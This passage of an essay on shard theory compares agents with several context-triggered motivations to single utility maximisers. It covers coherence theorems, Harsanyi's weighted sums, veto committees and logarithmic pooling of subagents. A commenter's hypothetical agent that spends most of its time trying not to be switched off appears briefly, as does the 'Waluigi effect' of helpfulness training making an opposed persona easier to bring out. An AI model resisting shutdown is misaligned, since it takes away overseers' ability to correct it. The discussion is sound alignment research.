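Kwa's objection starts from a contrast between circuits and utility terms. A circuit that activates in a certain context biases the agent towards certain actions, while a term in a utility function scores outcomes. He gave three ways in which an agent made of shards can differ from a utility maximiser:

- It can value different things from different states.
- It can care about actions or their near effects instead of their final consequences.
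- It saves computation by not evaluating its whole utility function at every decision.

The saving in computation may not affect behaviour, but the other two differences do. Suppose a person has a restaurant booking for this evening. Whenever they can see the photograph of their parents, they would pay £3 to swap the booking for dinner with their parents, and whenever they can't, they would pay £3 to swap back. Each time they enter and leave the room with the photograph, they could lose £6 and end up with their original booking.

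The same person would show the other behavioural difference if the photograph made them pick up the phone even when they knew the line was dead. A utility term for talking to their parents would give them no reason to do that. Keramati and Gutkin describe a real case that looks similar, in which thirsty animals would work for water only if it reached the mouth.

Kwa proposed looking for an agent whose preferences shift with identifiable cues but are otherwise coherent. The coherence matters because people can be inconsistent for many reasons, such as confusion or carelessness. Suppose someone met the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions both when the photograph was in view and when it was out of view, but with different utilities. The photograph would then account for the whole inconsistency, and it would be reasonable to hypothesise that the person had two motivations, one of which the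 photograph activated.

### Any policy maximises some utility function

The test assumes that we can recognise an agent that doesn't maximise a single utility function. In a post from 2018, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed that this is impossible if the utility function can depend on the agent's whole history, including its own actions. Take any policy, and let *h* be the history so far and *a* the next action. Define

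*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn. For the person with the photograph, this function gives 1 for paying £3 when the photograph comes into view and 1 for paying £3 when it goes out of view. The person therefore gets the highest possible score all day, even as their money runs out.

A commenter pointed out that the construction needs a small fix. If the policy's first action ends the agent's life, the policy earns a total of 1. An agent that disobeys at the first step and obeys at the next two earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so the policy is not optimal. If the function instead gives 0 for every step after the agent first disobeys, the disobedient agent earns 0 and the policy is optimal again. Shah replied that he had been assuming the agent lives forever, in which case either version works.

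Katja Grace illustrates the result with a creature that just twitches, which also maximises some utility function (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, AI Impacts, 2021). *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, also from AI Impacts, explains that this function could rank the creature's actual history above every other.

Shah was writing about whether advanced AI must pursue goals, but his construction also affects Turner's argument. People and the maze network each have a policy, so they also maximise one utility function in this sense. If that were enough to show that an agent has only one motivation, nobody could want food and company separately, and Turner says that people do. Turner's premise that AIXI maximises one utility function must therefore be about how AIXI arrives at its choices. Behaviour alone also can't show that an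 agent has no shards, because an agent with shards would fit some utility function just as well. Both conclusions are inferences from Shah's construction, and he did not make either claim himself.

The LessWrong response *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* calls Shah's argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. We can give "maximises a utility function" more content by restricting what the function can depend on. If only money and the evening's dinner count, no utility function fits the person who pays £6 a round trip. Kwa's test needs a restriction of this kind, and its result depends on that restriction. If the function can also depend on the photograph, the inconsistency disappears, as William's did when Dietrich and List allowed his preferences to depend on chocolate.

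### Trying the test on known agents

Even with a fixed list of outcomes, the test can wrongly detect a shift in motivation. When AIXI switched from food to water at the sight of a light, only its beliefs had changed, but an experimenter who recorded only its choices would see an otherwise coherent agent whose preference shifts with a cue.

Giving the agent a chance to avoid the cue helps tell the two cases apart. AIXI would give up some reward to see the light, whereas an agent that judged the future by its present want for food would give something up to avoid seeing it. But an agent whose shards are too short-sighted to take future cues into account would do neither, so the test must include many kinds of choice to distinguish beliefs from wants.

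The test can also miss separate mechanisms. If the dessert agent has one circuit for ice cream and another for cookies, and always adds their outputs correctly, its preferences never shift, so the test doesn't detect the two circuits.

An agent could pass Kwa's test without having any separate mechanisms. A program could store a list of every possible history, each paired with the action that the person with the photograph would take. Its preferences would shift when that person's do, although no part of it would deal with parents or restaurants. Such a list soon becomes too long to store. If the agent makes one yes-or-no observation per step, there are about a million possible sequences of observations after 20 steps and about 10<sup>30</sup> after 100. A real agent that shows the pattern over long periods must have a more compact mechanism, and a component that responds to the cue is a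 plausible one. Passing Kwa's test is therefore useful evidence about how an agent is constructed, although that evidence depends on what kinds of agent we expect to meet.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) made this sort of inference exact in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if we describe it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises. Their observer starts with even odds on the two descriptions and updates the odds by Bayes's rule as it watches the system act.

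The test used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to what is in the square ahead. A rule for the device assigns one of four moves to each of the 24 combinations of these, so there are about 10<sup>14</sup> possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle takes the shortest path to one of the balloons, with some mistakes. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favoured by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was favoured by about 900 to one. The agent description was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device was still less likely to get there.

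One path is directly relevant to motivations that come and go, because the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another before reaching it. An agent with a single fixed goal was about a trillion times less likely to take this path than a device was. When Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal with probability 1/(*t* + 1) at each step *t*, it was about 700 trillion times more likely to take the path than the device was.

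One could run a version of Kwa's test in which the probability of switching depends on a cue, such as a photograph, and check whether the predictions improve. Orseau and colleagues did not try this. Their agent also has only one goal at a time, so the method as it stands could not detect that someone wants food and company at once.

The method partly answers Shah. In its most general form, it gives less weight to utility functions with longer descriptions. Shah's function has to contain the whole policy, so it should take about as long to describe as the corresponding device, and describing the system as an agent has no advantage. This last step is an inference, but it explains why a twitching creature need not count as an agent even though some utility function fits its behaviour.

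However, the weights are partly a matter of choice. If the observer ignores computing time, they can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best actions from the goal. The agent description's probability can then exceed the device description's by at most a fixed factor. If the observer penalises slow devices, everything may look like an agent, because the agent description isn't penalised for planning time. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on utility functions, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

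We also cannot infer from the probability how the system works. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, contained a network that could choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues point out that it is very natural to describe this network as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights, even though the network is entirely reactive.

### Choosing by checklist

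A theorem from economics shows more precisely how separate parts can produce the choices of a single utility function. *A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) shows that choosing by going through a list of desirable properties is nearly equivalent to maximising utility, though psychologists had often contrasted the two.

The chooser considers the properties in a fixed order. At each one, they discard every remaining option that lacks the property, unless all the remaining options lack it. The dessert agent needs to check only two properties, whether an option includes ice cream and whether it includes a cookie.

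| Options on offer | Ice cream question | Cookie question | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, ice cream, cookie, neither | Removes cookie and neither | Removes ice cream | Both |
| Ice cream, neither | Removes neither | Removes nothing | Ice cream |
| Both, ice cream | Removes nothing | Removes ice cream | Both |
| Ice cream | Removes nothing | Removes nothing | Ice cream |

Either question can affect the choice whether or not the other does, so all four combinations occur. Yet the agent always picks the option with the highest utility. In a 2008 working paper, Mandler and colleagues show how to construct a utility function from any such list. An option gets 1/3 if it has the first property, 1/9 if it has the second, 1/27 if it has the third, and so on, and its utility is the sum. Here both desserts together get 4/9, ice cream alone 3/9, a cookie alone 1/9 and neither 0. Each property outweighs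 all the later ones together, so the sum ranks the options exactly as the list does.

The theorem also works in the other direction. If an agent's utility function has *n* different levels, it can choose with *k* questions, where *k* is the smallest whole number for which 2<sup>*k*</sup> is at least *n*. Twenty questions are enough for a million levels. For eight options ranked from 1 to 8, with 8 the best, three are enough:

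1. Is the option 8, 7, 6 or 5?
2. Is it 8, 7, 4 or 3?
3. Is it 8, 6, 4 or 2?

If the options are 6, 5 and 3, question 1 removes 3, question 2 removes nothing because neither 6 nor 5 qualifies, and question 3 removes 5.

The equivalence is only "nearly" complete because of infinite sets of options. A utility maximiser who chooses among finitely many options at a time can always use a list that settles each choice after finitely many questions. With infinitely many options, such as all the numbers from 0 up to some limit, a list may keep narrowing the choice without ever settling it.

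An agent that maximises one utility function can therefore contain parts that become relevant independently of one another, but the theorem doesn't show that those parts are motivations. The three questions about ranks are efficient, but nobody has a separate desire for options 8, 6, 4 and 2. The dessert questions look more like wants only because the agent likes each dessert whatever else it has. If both together were worth 8, the agent would prefer ice cream alone, and its second question would have to be whether the option includes exactly one dessert.

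The choices don't determine the number of questions either. Under a rule that Mandler and colleagues discuss for treating children with pneumonia, doctors withhold a certain antibiotic if the fever has lasted less than two days, withhold it if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribe it. Doctors could reach the same decisions by checking a single compound property that picks out the right treatment for each kind of child. This would be harder to use, but nobody could tell from the prescriptions which procedure the doctors had followed.

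The constructed utility function also ranks only outcomes that are certain, so its ranking of gambles may differ from the agent's. Kokotajlo's values of 10 for ice cream and 5 for a cookie make a certain cookie better than a 40 per cent chance of ice cream, by 5 to 4, but values of 1/3 and 1/9 make the gamble better.

The list must stay the same in every situation. Mandler and colleagues give the example of a shopper who looks first for cameras on the top shelf, then for those within a price range, and then for black ones. If two shops stocked the same cameras on different shelves, the shopper could buy a different one in each. The theorem does not cover this case. It also would not cover an agent whose questions changed when it saw a photograph, which is the kind of agent Kwa's test is meant to detect.

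### AIXI as a specification

If shards are a matter of implementation, AIXI is an awkward example for Turner to use. Hutter's equation determines which action AIXI takes after each history, but it does not describe a machine that finds this action. Whether AIXI has two motivational circuits is therefore undefined until someone specifies an implementation. This is an inference from Hutter's definition of AIXI, not a published result, though it fits how Orseau and colleagues describe agents by what they optimise.

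We can see the problem by comparing two programs. AIXI is incomputable, so both programs run a simpler agent that has a limited lifetime and considers only a short list of environments. The first program has one evaluator, which adds up all the reward the agent can expect from each action. The second has two modules, one that adds up the reward expected at steps when the agent perceives food and one that adds up the reward expected at all other steps.

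| Action | Food module | Other module | Single evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Pick up the phone | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second program adds the two modules' results, so it also gets 0.7 and 0.5, and both programs go to the kitchen. To avoid the error of Russell and Zimdars's separate learners, the two modules must assume the same later behaviour. The program can ensure this by working backwards from the last step of the agent's life, choosing the action with the highest combined total at each point. Each reward then counts in exactly one module's total, and the two programs choose the same action after every history.

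An engineer could disable the second program's food module, and the program would then pick up the phone, because 0.5 is more than 0.1. The module also makes no difference to the choice when every available action leads to the same expected reward from food. The first program has no food module to disable. By Turner's standard, only the second program has some claim to two motivational circuits, although both programs carry out the same specification.

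Turner could answer that the division is artificial, since we could also give one module the even-numbered steps and another the odd-numbered ones, and nobody would call those motivations. This objection is fair, but it depends on what makes a circuit motivational, which his definition leaves open. He could also stipulate that AIXI computes a single sum of rewards, as its equation suggests. His verdict would then be correct for that machine, but not for every machine that makes AIXI's choices, because we can rewrite the same equation with two sums.

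Kwa's approach needs no stipulation. In every state, AIXI judges actions by expected total reward, and it values each one only for the reward that follows. If we describe outcomes by their total reward and allow for what AIXI has learned, it shows neither of the two behavioural differences, whichever program implements it. Kwa's criteria support Turner's conclusion about AIXI, but not his claim that shards are purely a matter of implementation.

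### Learned responses and fresh calculation

In *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory*, Beren Millidge argues that an AIXI-like planner would form no shards. His argument relies on a distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out the best action afresh each time, while an amortised one applies responses it learned earlier. He thinks of shards as stored behaviours, which a direct planner doesn't have.

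He takes shards to be fairly independent subnetworks that compete to determine the action, but he does not think every amortised learner must work this way. A network might use most of its computation to interpret the situation, then select a single action with no competition. Or its circuits might be so entangled that each reward slightly changes all of them. He regarded the evidence in 2022 as mixed. Image-recognition networks seemed closer to one large entangled circuit, while researchers had found some fairly separate circuits in language models. Almost nobody had studied the inside of large networks trained by reinforcement, and the maze study had not yet appeared.

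Direct optimisation does not rule out separate parts either. The two-module program works out every action afresh, but an engineer can disable one module and leave the other running. Millidge's conclusion therefore depends on the original theory's link between shards and past reinforcement, which Turner's 2024 definition drops.

The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation helps to explain where Kwa's behavioural differences might come from. Someone who has learned to turn left for a good restaurant may still turn left from habit after it has moved, even though they know the new address. A direct optimiser would use the new address at once. However, an amortised agent can act as a direct optimiser would in situations like those it learned from, so the difference shows only when circumstances change.

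An agent could also combine the two, with the stored part supplying the goals and fresh calculation finding the means. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that a shard sometimes directly promotes an action, such as licking a lollipop in view, and sometimes competes for control of a local optimiser, which then finds the action with the highest combined score from the competing shards.

Turner likewise holds that agents with shards can reason a great deal about consequences. In a discussion of the maze experiments, he distinguished deciding on the basis of predicted consequences from searching for whatever best serves an objective that is the same in every situation. Someone whose wish to see their parents has just become active can compare trains, check the weather and plan the whole weekend. They are deciding on the basis of predicted consequences, but their objective is not the same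 in every situation, because a different wish might have been active an hour earlier.

A commenter offered an even bet that Dreamer, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, would reach the cheese in more than 90 per cent of the test mazes with the same training. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by that, but expected that researchers would probably still find a working cheese vector if the type of network were the same. If a network nearly always reached the cheese but still had separate directions for the cheese and the corner, it could look like a simple cheese-seeker in Kwa's test and still meet Turner's definition.

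## Whether several motivations merge into one utility function

The agents compared so far keep the motivations they start with. An agent that could revise itself might merge them, because motivations that repeatedly conflict could each be better satisfied under a single plan. If such agents tend to end up maximising one utility function, Turner's contrast between shards and AIXI may only be between early and late stages of an agent's development.

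### Dogs and diamonds

In an online discussion, Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards would eventually turn into something like an expected utility maximiser, either through a compromise among its shards or because one coalition of shards overpowered the rest. Turner agreed that many such agents would settle into expected utility maximisation, though he considered this a fairly mild claim.

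In Turner's example, an agent cares about dogs in some situations and diamonds in others. While it is working, the dog shard makes it daydream about dogs, so it works less well and, over its life, gets fewer diamonds and spends less time caring for dogs. By the standards of both shards, the daydreaming is a mistake. He expects that an agent with enough time and enough ability to modify itself would adopt a way of deciding that avoids such mistakes.

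However, Turner thinks the agent would adopt a utility function because it is useful, rather than exist to serve it, and that the agent's existing shards would influence which function it adopts. Suppose a proposed function would score highest if the agent filled half the universe with tiny dog-like objects and the other half with tiny diamond-like ones. If the agent could foresee this, its shards would count against adopting the function. Turner therefore expects something closer to a rule of thumb that works well in the situations the agent is likely to meet. He sees little point in the agent spending a lot of computation on strange situations it doesn't expect.

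Dai asked why the agent would stop there. He reasoned that an explicit utility function that fully represented both values would prevent interference even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with other agents. He also worried that shards might not be very intelligent and could pick a bad function by mistake. Explicit maximisation seemed to him the best guess, but he did not claim it was inevitable.

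Both expect a compromise that covers ordinary life, but they disagree about how much further it would extend. Neither expects the agent to end up caring about only one thing. Replying to a critic in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Turner wrote that getting an agent to settle on optimising a single familiar quantity, such as diamonds, was "probably extremely hard and anti-natural". An agent that cares about both dogs and diamonds can still have a single utility function, with a term for each.

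Turner's example also assumes that both shards influence how the agent revises itself. But which shards are active depends on context, so the agent might revise itself when only one is active. An agent that rewrote itself while looking at diamonds, with no dog in sight, might judge the revision only by its current motivation, as the flag agent did. It could then end up with one utility function that gives no weight to dogs, rather than a compromise between the two shards.

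### Harsanyi's weighted sum

If every motivation is represented, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi describes the form a good compromise must take. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state it for a machine that acts over time on behalf of two people, whom they call principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. If the principals agree about the likely results of every policy, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

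*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>,

where *U*<sub>1</sub> and *U*<sub>2</sub> are their utility functions and the weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> never change.

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point on a graph, with its value to the dog shard on one axis and its value to the diamond shard on the other. Suppose the dogs-and-diamonds agent has four policies. Caring for dogs all day is worth 10 to the dog shard and 0 to the diamond shard, and the reverse is true of mining all day. A sensible timetable is worth 7 to each, and the same timetable with daydreaming is worth 6 to each. The agent could choose between two policies by tossing a coin with any bias, which makes every point on the line between them available. The available points therefore form a region without dents. At any point on its upper right edge, we can draw a straight line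 that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

If the weights add up to 1, the timetable is best when the weight on dogs is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent should spend all day with dogs if the weight is higher, and all day mining if it is lower. No choice of weights makes the daydreaming policy best, because it is worse for both shards.

Critch and Russell also state the converse, that every policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto-optimal. This is true if both weights are positive. If the weight on diamonds is zero, a policy worth 10 to the dog shard and 0 to the diamond shard ties with one worth 10 and 3, so the first can maximise the sum without being Pareto-optimal.

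The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so something else has to, such as bargaining or the relative strength of the shards. The weights also have no meaning until we choose a scale for each utility function, since doubling every number in one function has the same effect as doubling its weight. The theorem assumes that each party already has a utility function over everything that could happen. A shard that is only a reflex, like the baby's early grab for juice, has no such function, so the theorem doesn't apply to it yet.

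### Weights that follow predictions

Harsanyi's result changes if the parties disagree about the facts. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a Pareto-optimal policy must then give more weight over time to whichever party predicted the machine's observations better.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that can give the whole cake to either of them or split it. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none, and neither cares what colour it is. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

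No fixed weights can produce this arrangement. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it all to Bob if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it all to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and splits it if her weight is in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, options tie, so the robot can treat the colours differently, but either Alice or Bob still expects no more than 20.

To find the right policy, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what the robot has seen. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and Alice had given the observation a probability of 0.8 and Bob 0.2, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing each by their total gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second observation with the same probabilities, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06. The robot also evaluates each action for Alice using Alice's beliefs,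 and for Bob using Bob's.

A disagreement changes the robot's choice only if it is large enough. If Alice were only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, the weights would move from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would still split the cake. This is the right choice, because each of them would expect only 18 from the bet.

The calculation has the same form as Bayes's rule, but Critch stresses that it means something different. AIXI's weights are beliefs about which environment it is in, and AIXI cannot expect them to move in any particular direction. In the cake example, the weights are Alice's and Bob's influence over the robot, which they are betting on the colour of the cake. Each expects their own weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

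Critch and Russell prove that the policy of an agent whose priorities shift in this way is also optimal for one combined decision problem with a single utility function. In that problem, a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether Alice's world and utility function apply or Bob's do. The starting weights are the probabilities of the two results, and the agent learns about the toss from what it observes. It therefore maximises the expectation of one function throughout, as Dewey's agent with a pool of utility functions does, even though neither Alice nor Bob believes that anyone tossed a coin.

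The weights could shift between shards only if the shards had learned to make different predictions, for instance if the dog shard predicted a kennel on the next street and the diamond shard predicted a jeweller's. In Pope and Turner's account, the baby's shards draw on one model of the world. If they share all its predictions, the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. Critch and Russell also assume that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

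### Committees with a veto

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that a system can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says financial markets led him to this view. Although nobody can reliably extract money from an ideal market, economists have shown that the market as a whole need not maximise expected utility, because its preferences can depend on the path it has taken.

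Wentworth compares two paths by which a market goes from holding 100 shares each of Apple and Google to holding 150 of each. After one path, its traders might exchange the shares one for one, while after the other they might demand two Google shares for one Apple share. The rate depends on which traders became richer along the way.

To use our own figures, suppose two traders together hold 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. The first always keeps 80 per cent of their wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while the second always keeps 20 per cent in Apple. If they are equally rich, half of their total wealth is in each company, so an Apple share is worth the same as a Google share. If the first trader has seven ninths of the wealth, two thirds of the total is in Apple, so an Apple share is worth two Google shares. The market would therefore accept different trades in the two cases,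 even though it holds the same shares.

Wentworth's general model is a committee in which every member can veto a change. We can model the dogs-and-diamonds agent as a committee with two members, one that cares only about the number of dogs and one that cares only about the number of diamonds. The agent accepts a change only if it increases one number without decreasing the other.

Suppose the committee has 5 dogs and 5 diamonds. It would accept a sixth dog, but it would refuse to exchange its 5 dogs and 5 diamonds for 8 dogs and 4 diamonds, and it would refuse the reverse exchange if it had 8 and 4. It would also refuse to exchange 6 dogs and 5 diamonds for 8 and 4, or the reverse. An agent that was indifferent between the first two outcomes would accept 6 dogs and 5 diamonds in exchange for 8 and 4, because of the extra dog. No utility function can describe the committee's preferences,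 since it would have to give 8 dogs and 4 diamonds the same value as both 5 dogs and 5 diamonds and 6 dogs and 5 diamonds, although the committee prefers the last of these to the second.

Nobody can exploit the committee through a series of trades. Each trade it accepts leaves it with at least as many dogs and diamonds as before and more of at least one, so it can never end up with fewer of either than it started with.

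### Whether exploitation forces a single function

The committee violates completeness, the condition that the agent can compare any two options. Philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the common claim that coherence theorems show any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. The theorems people cite assume completeness, or something like it, so they can't show that an agent without it will suffer a loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, as Levine states it, has completeness as one of its four conditions, and the argument from exploitation that he adds concerns only circular preferences.

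An agent with incomplete preferences can still end up worse off if it chooses carelessly. Suppose it has 6 dogs and 5 diamonds and, instead of vetoing changes it has no preference about, accepts them at random. It might trade its holdings for 8 dogs and 4 diamonds, then trade those for 5 dogs and 5 diamonds. It has no preference against either trade, but together they leave it with one fewer dog. Thornley proposes that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up 6 dogs and 5 diamonds, it would then refuse 5 dogs and 5 diamonds, which avoids the loss without making its preferences complete.

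An agent that follows this rule has to remember what it has turned down, so its choices depend on its history, as the market's do. Shah's construction still fits a utility function to the agent's behaviour, provided the function can depend on the whole history. But such a function doesn't specify how many diamonds a dog is worth, which is what people usually want to know when they ask whether two motivations have merged.

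### Why a committee might complete its preferences

Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such committees nevertheless tend to complete their preferences, because every member can expect to gain by agreeing to some trades in advance. Suppose a coin toss will determine whether the dogs-and-diamonds committee is offered 3 dogs for 1 diamond or 3 diamonds for 1 dog. If the members wait for the toss, one of them will veto whichever trade comes up, and the committee will gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each member expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 more of what it cares about.

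With this agreement, the committee acts as if it had an exchange rate between dogs and diamonds. Let *w* be the weight on dogs and 1 − *w* the weight on diamonds. An agent that maximises the weighted sum accepts the trade on heads if 3*w* is more than 1 − *w*, which means *w* is above 1/4. It accepts the trade on tails if *w* is below 3/4. Any weight between these limits fits the agreement, but trades offered on different terms could narrow the range. If the members have the same beliefs and keep looking for such agreements, they are looking for a Pareto-optimal policy. By Harsanyi's theorem, such a policy must maximise a weighted sum.

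Thornley's objection is compatible with this argument. Thornley argues that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without choosing anything worse than what it has turned down. The committee that refuses both trades does this, but it misses a policy that both members would have preferred before the toss. It therefore has a reason to merge its preferences even though nobody can exploit it.

To act on this reason, the members must be able to commit in advance. Once the coin lands on heads, the diamond member would rather veto the trade. Critch and Russell recognise the same problem in contracts between people, which work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after the implicit bets have been settled. A committee can't get the gain if its members keep their vetoes until the last moment. An agent could get it by rewriting its own decision procedure, which is why Turner's condition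 about self-modification matters a great deal.

These arguments also help with Turner and Dai's disagreement about how far the compromise extends. In Critch and Russell's theorem, an action's value to each party is weighted by the probability that party gave to what the agent has observed. If both parties gave it zero probability, the agent can do anything and still be Pareto-optimal. Agreeing on what to do in a very unlikely situation usually gains the parties very little, unless a great deal is at stake, and the gain may not justify the computation needed to reach the agreement. Turner's rule of thumb is therefore a reasonable stopping point for an agent with limited computation. Without that limit, nothing prevents the agent from having the complete utility function that Dai expects.

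Motivations can also merge partially. A commenter in another discussion of utility maximisation listed agents that would look to us as if they maximised a single quantity, although no single utility function governs them. One pursues the quantity for one second in every five and spends the other four trying not to be switched off. Another violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions only in rare or unimportant choices.

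### Ngo's criticism

None of these results explains how a shard acquires a utility function. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, complained that advocates of shard theory neglect this question. He thought much of the theory only restated a common view among machine learning researchers, that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He thought a more useful version would describe a gradual scale from heuristics to agents, in which simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more consistently. In his example, ordinary moral shards, such as caring about other people's welfare, combine into a utilitarian subagent that judges everything by its consequences.

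Another commenter similarly argued that shard theory begins with simple rules, such as going to a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but explains little of what happens in between. The commenter thought the old mystery of how heuristics become a rational agent therefore recurs inside the agent's head. Turner replied that he had discussed the matter in a few places, including his exchange with Dai, but agreed that the gap was substantial.

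### Agents as probability distributions

Ngo later worked on a mathematical theory of how parts combine. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. The agent gives high probability to the outcomes it favours and tries to bring about. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They define utility this way because training usually rewards a language model for giving a high log-probability to the text in its training data.

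They compare two ways to combine agents *P*<sub>1</sub> to *P*<sub>n</sub> with weights β<sub>1</sub> to β<sub>n</sub> that add up to 1. A linear pool is the weighted average of their probabilities. A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

*P*(*o*) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × *P*<sub>n</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>n</sub></sup> / *Z*.

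Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant, so this is Harsanyi's sum again. But the outcome with the highest total is only the most probable one, so the combined agent doesn't always choose it.

A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own. The table uses equal weights and natural logarithms, and shows a dog member and a diamond member that both like having dogs and diamonds together.

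| | Dog member alone | Diamond member alone | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs only | 0.200 | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| Diamonds only | 0.002 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.101 |
| Dogs and diamonds | 0.798 | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.798 |
| Each member's expected utility | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.40 | −0.97 |

Both members gain from the logarithmic pool because it moves probability from each one's second choice to the outcome they both prefer. Lee and colleagues prove that logarithmic pools that benefit every member exist for any number of members if there are at least three possible outcomes.

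With only two outcomes, pooling cannot benefit every member. The pool's probability for the first outcome always lies between the members' own probabilities. If the members favour different outcomes, the pool gives each member's favoured outcome a lower probability than that member does. If they favour the same outcome, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the pool gives it 0.79, so the member with 0.9 is worse off.

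Lee and colleagues also prove that a linear pool can never benefit one member without harming another. The reason lies in how spread out the distributions are, which we can measure by their entropy, *H*. A member's gain is

*H*(*P<sub>i</sub>*) − *H*(*P*) − KL(*P* ‖ *P<sub>i</sub>*),

where the last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A member can therefore gain only if the pool is less spread out than the member is alone. Averaging distributions makes them at least as spread out as they were on average, so a linear pool can't be less spread out than all its members.

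Even logarithmic pooling can't benefit every member of some groups, whatever positive weights it uses. For example, suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With equal weights, each member's expected utility falls from −0.80 to −1.41, and changing the weights to help one member leaves the other even worse off. Lee and colleagues show that a member can also gain from joining a group while one of that member's own subagents loses.

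We can learn less about shards from these results than the words "benefit" and "subagent" suggest. The dog member gains in the table because it is somewhat random when alone, and the pool is less random. An ordinary maximiser with the same preferences would already choose dogs and diamonds together every time, so it would gain nothing by joining. The results describe when certain distributions can combine to their mutual benefit, but not how training would bring the members together, so Ngo's question about how unified agents form remains largely open.

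### Whether the parts survive the merger

When shards turn into something else, as Dai and Turner discuss, the agent's preferences could merge into one, and so could the mechanisms that produce its choices. Harsanyi's and Critch's theorems concern only preferences. They specify which policy the agent should follow, but many different mechanisms can carry out the same policy.

Suppose the dogs-and-diamonds agent has merged its preferences and now values one dog as much as one diamond. It could make the same choices with its two old evaluators or with a single new one, just as the two programs both went to the kitchen.

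The merger removes one kind of activation. Before it, seeing a dog increased the dog shard's influence, even when this led to daydreaming that served neither motivation. Afterwards, dogs have the same weight whether or not the agent sees one, so Kwa's test for preferences that shift with a cue would no longer detect any. But the dog evaluator could still affect some choices and not others, and an engineer could still switch it off separately.

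We also can't work backwards from a unified agent to the parts it came from. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent of the kind they study is the logarithmic pool of as many different subagents as we like. If two subagents have equal weight, we can add any amount to one's utilities and subtract it from the other's without changing the combined agent, as with the dessert agent's reward and penalty for rain. Lee and colleagues caution that these subagents need not match any particular circuit in a trained network.

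Where separate parts do survive, their weights may be unable to vary independently. Lee and colleagues treat a language model as a pool of personas. They prove that, for small changes, if the weight of a helpful persona rises while the model's overall behaviour stays almost the same, the weight of some opposed persona must also rise, unless the weights of other personas on the helpful side fall. They offer this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out.

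An agent that has merged its motivations into one utility function has a reason to fix their weights. If the dog evaluator could still raise its own weight whenever a dog appeared, the agent would sometimes give up two diamonds for one dog, which is a loss by the function it now maximises. But the agent would gain nothing by removing the separate evaluators, as long as their outputs still added up to the same total.

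## The best agent under limited computation

So far, an agent that has merged its motivations has had no reason to keep its separate evaluators. This changes if using computation lowers the agent's utility. Two programs that make the same choices can then differ in value, because one of them takes longer or uses more energy.

### From the best action to the best program

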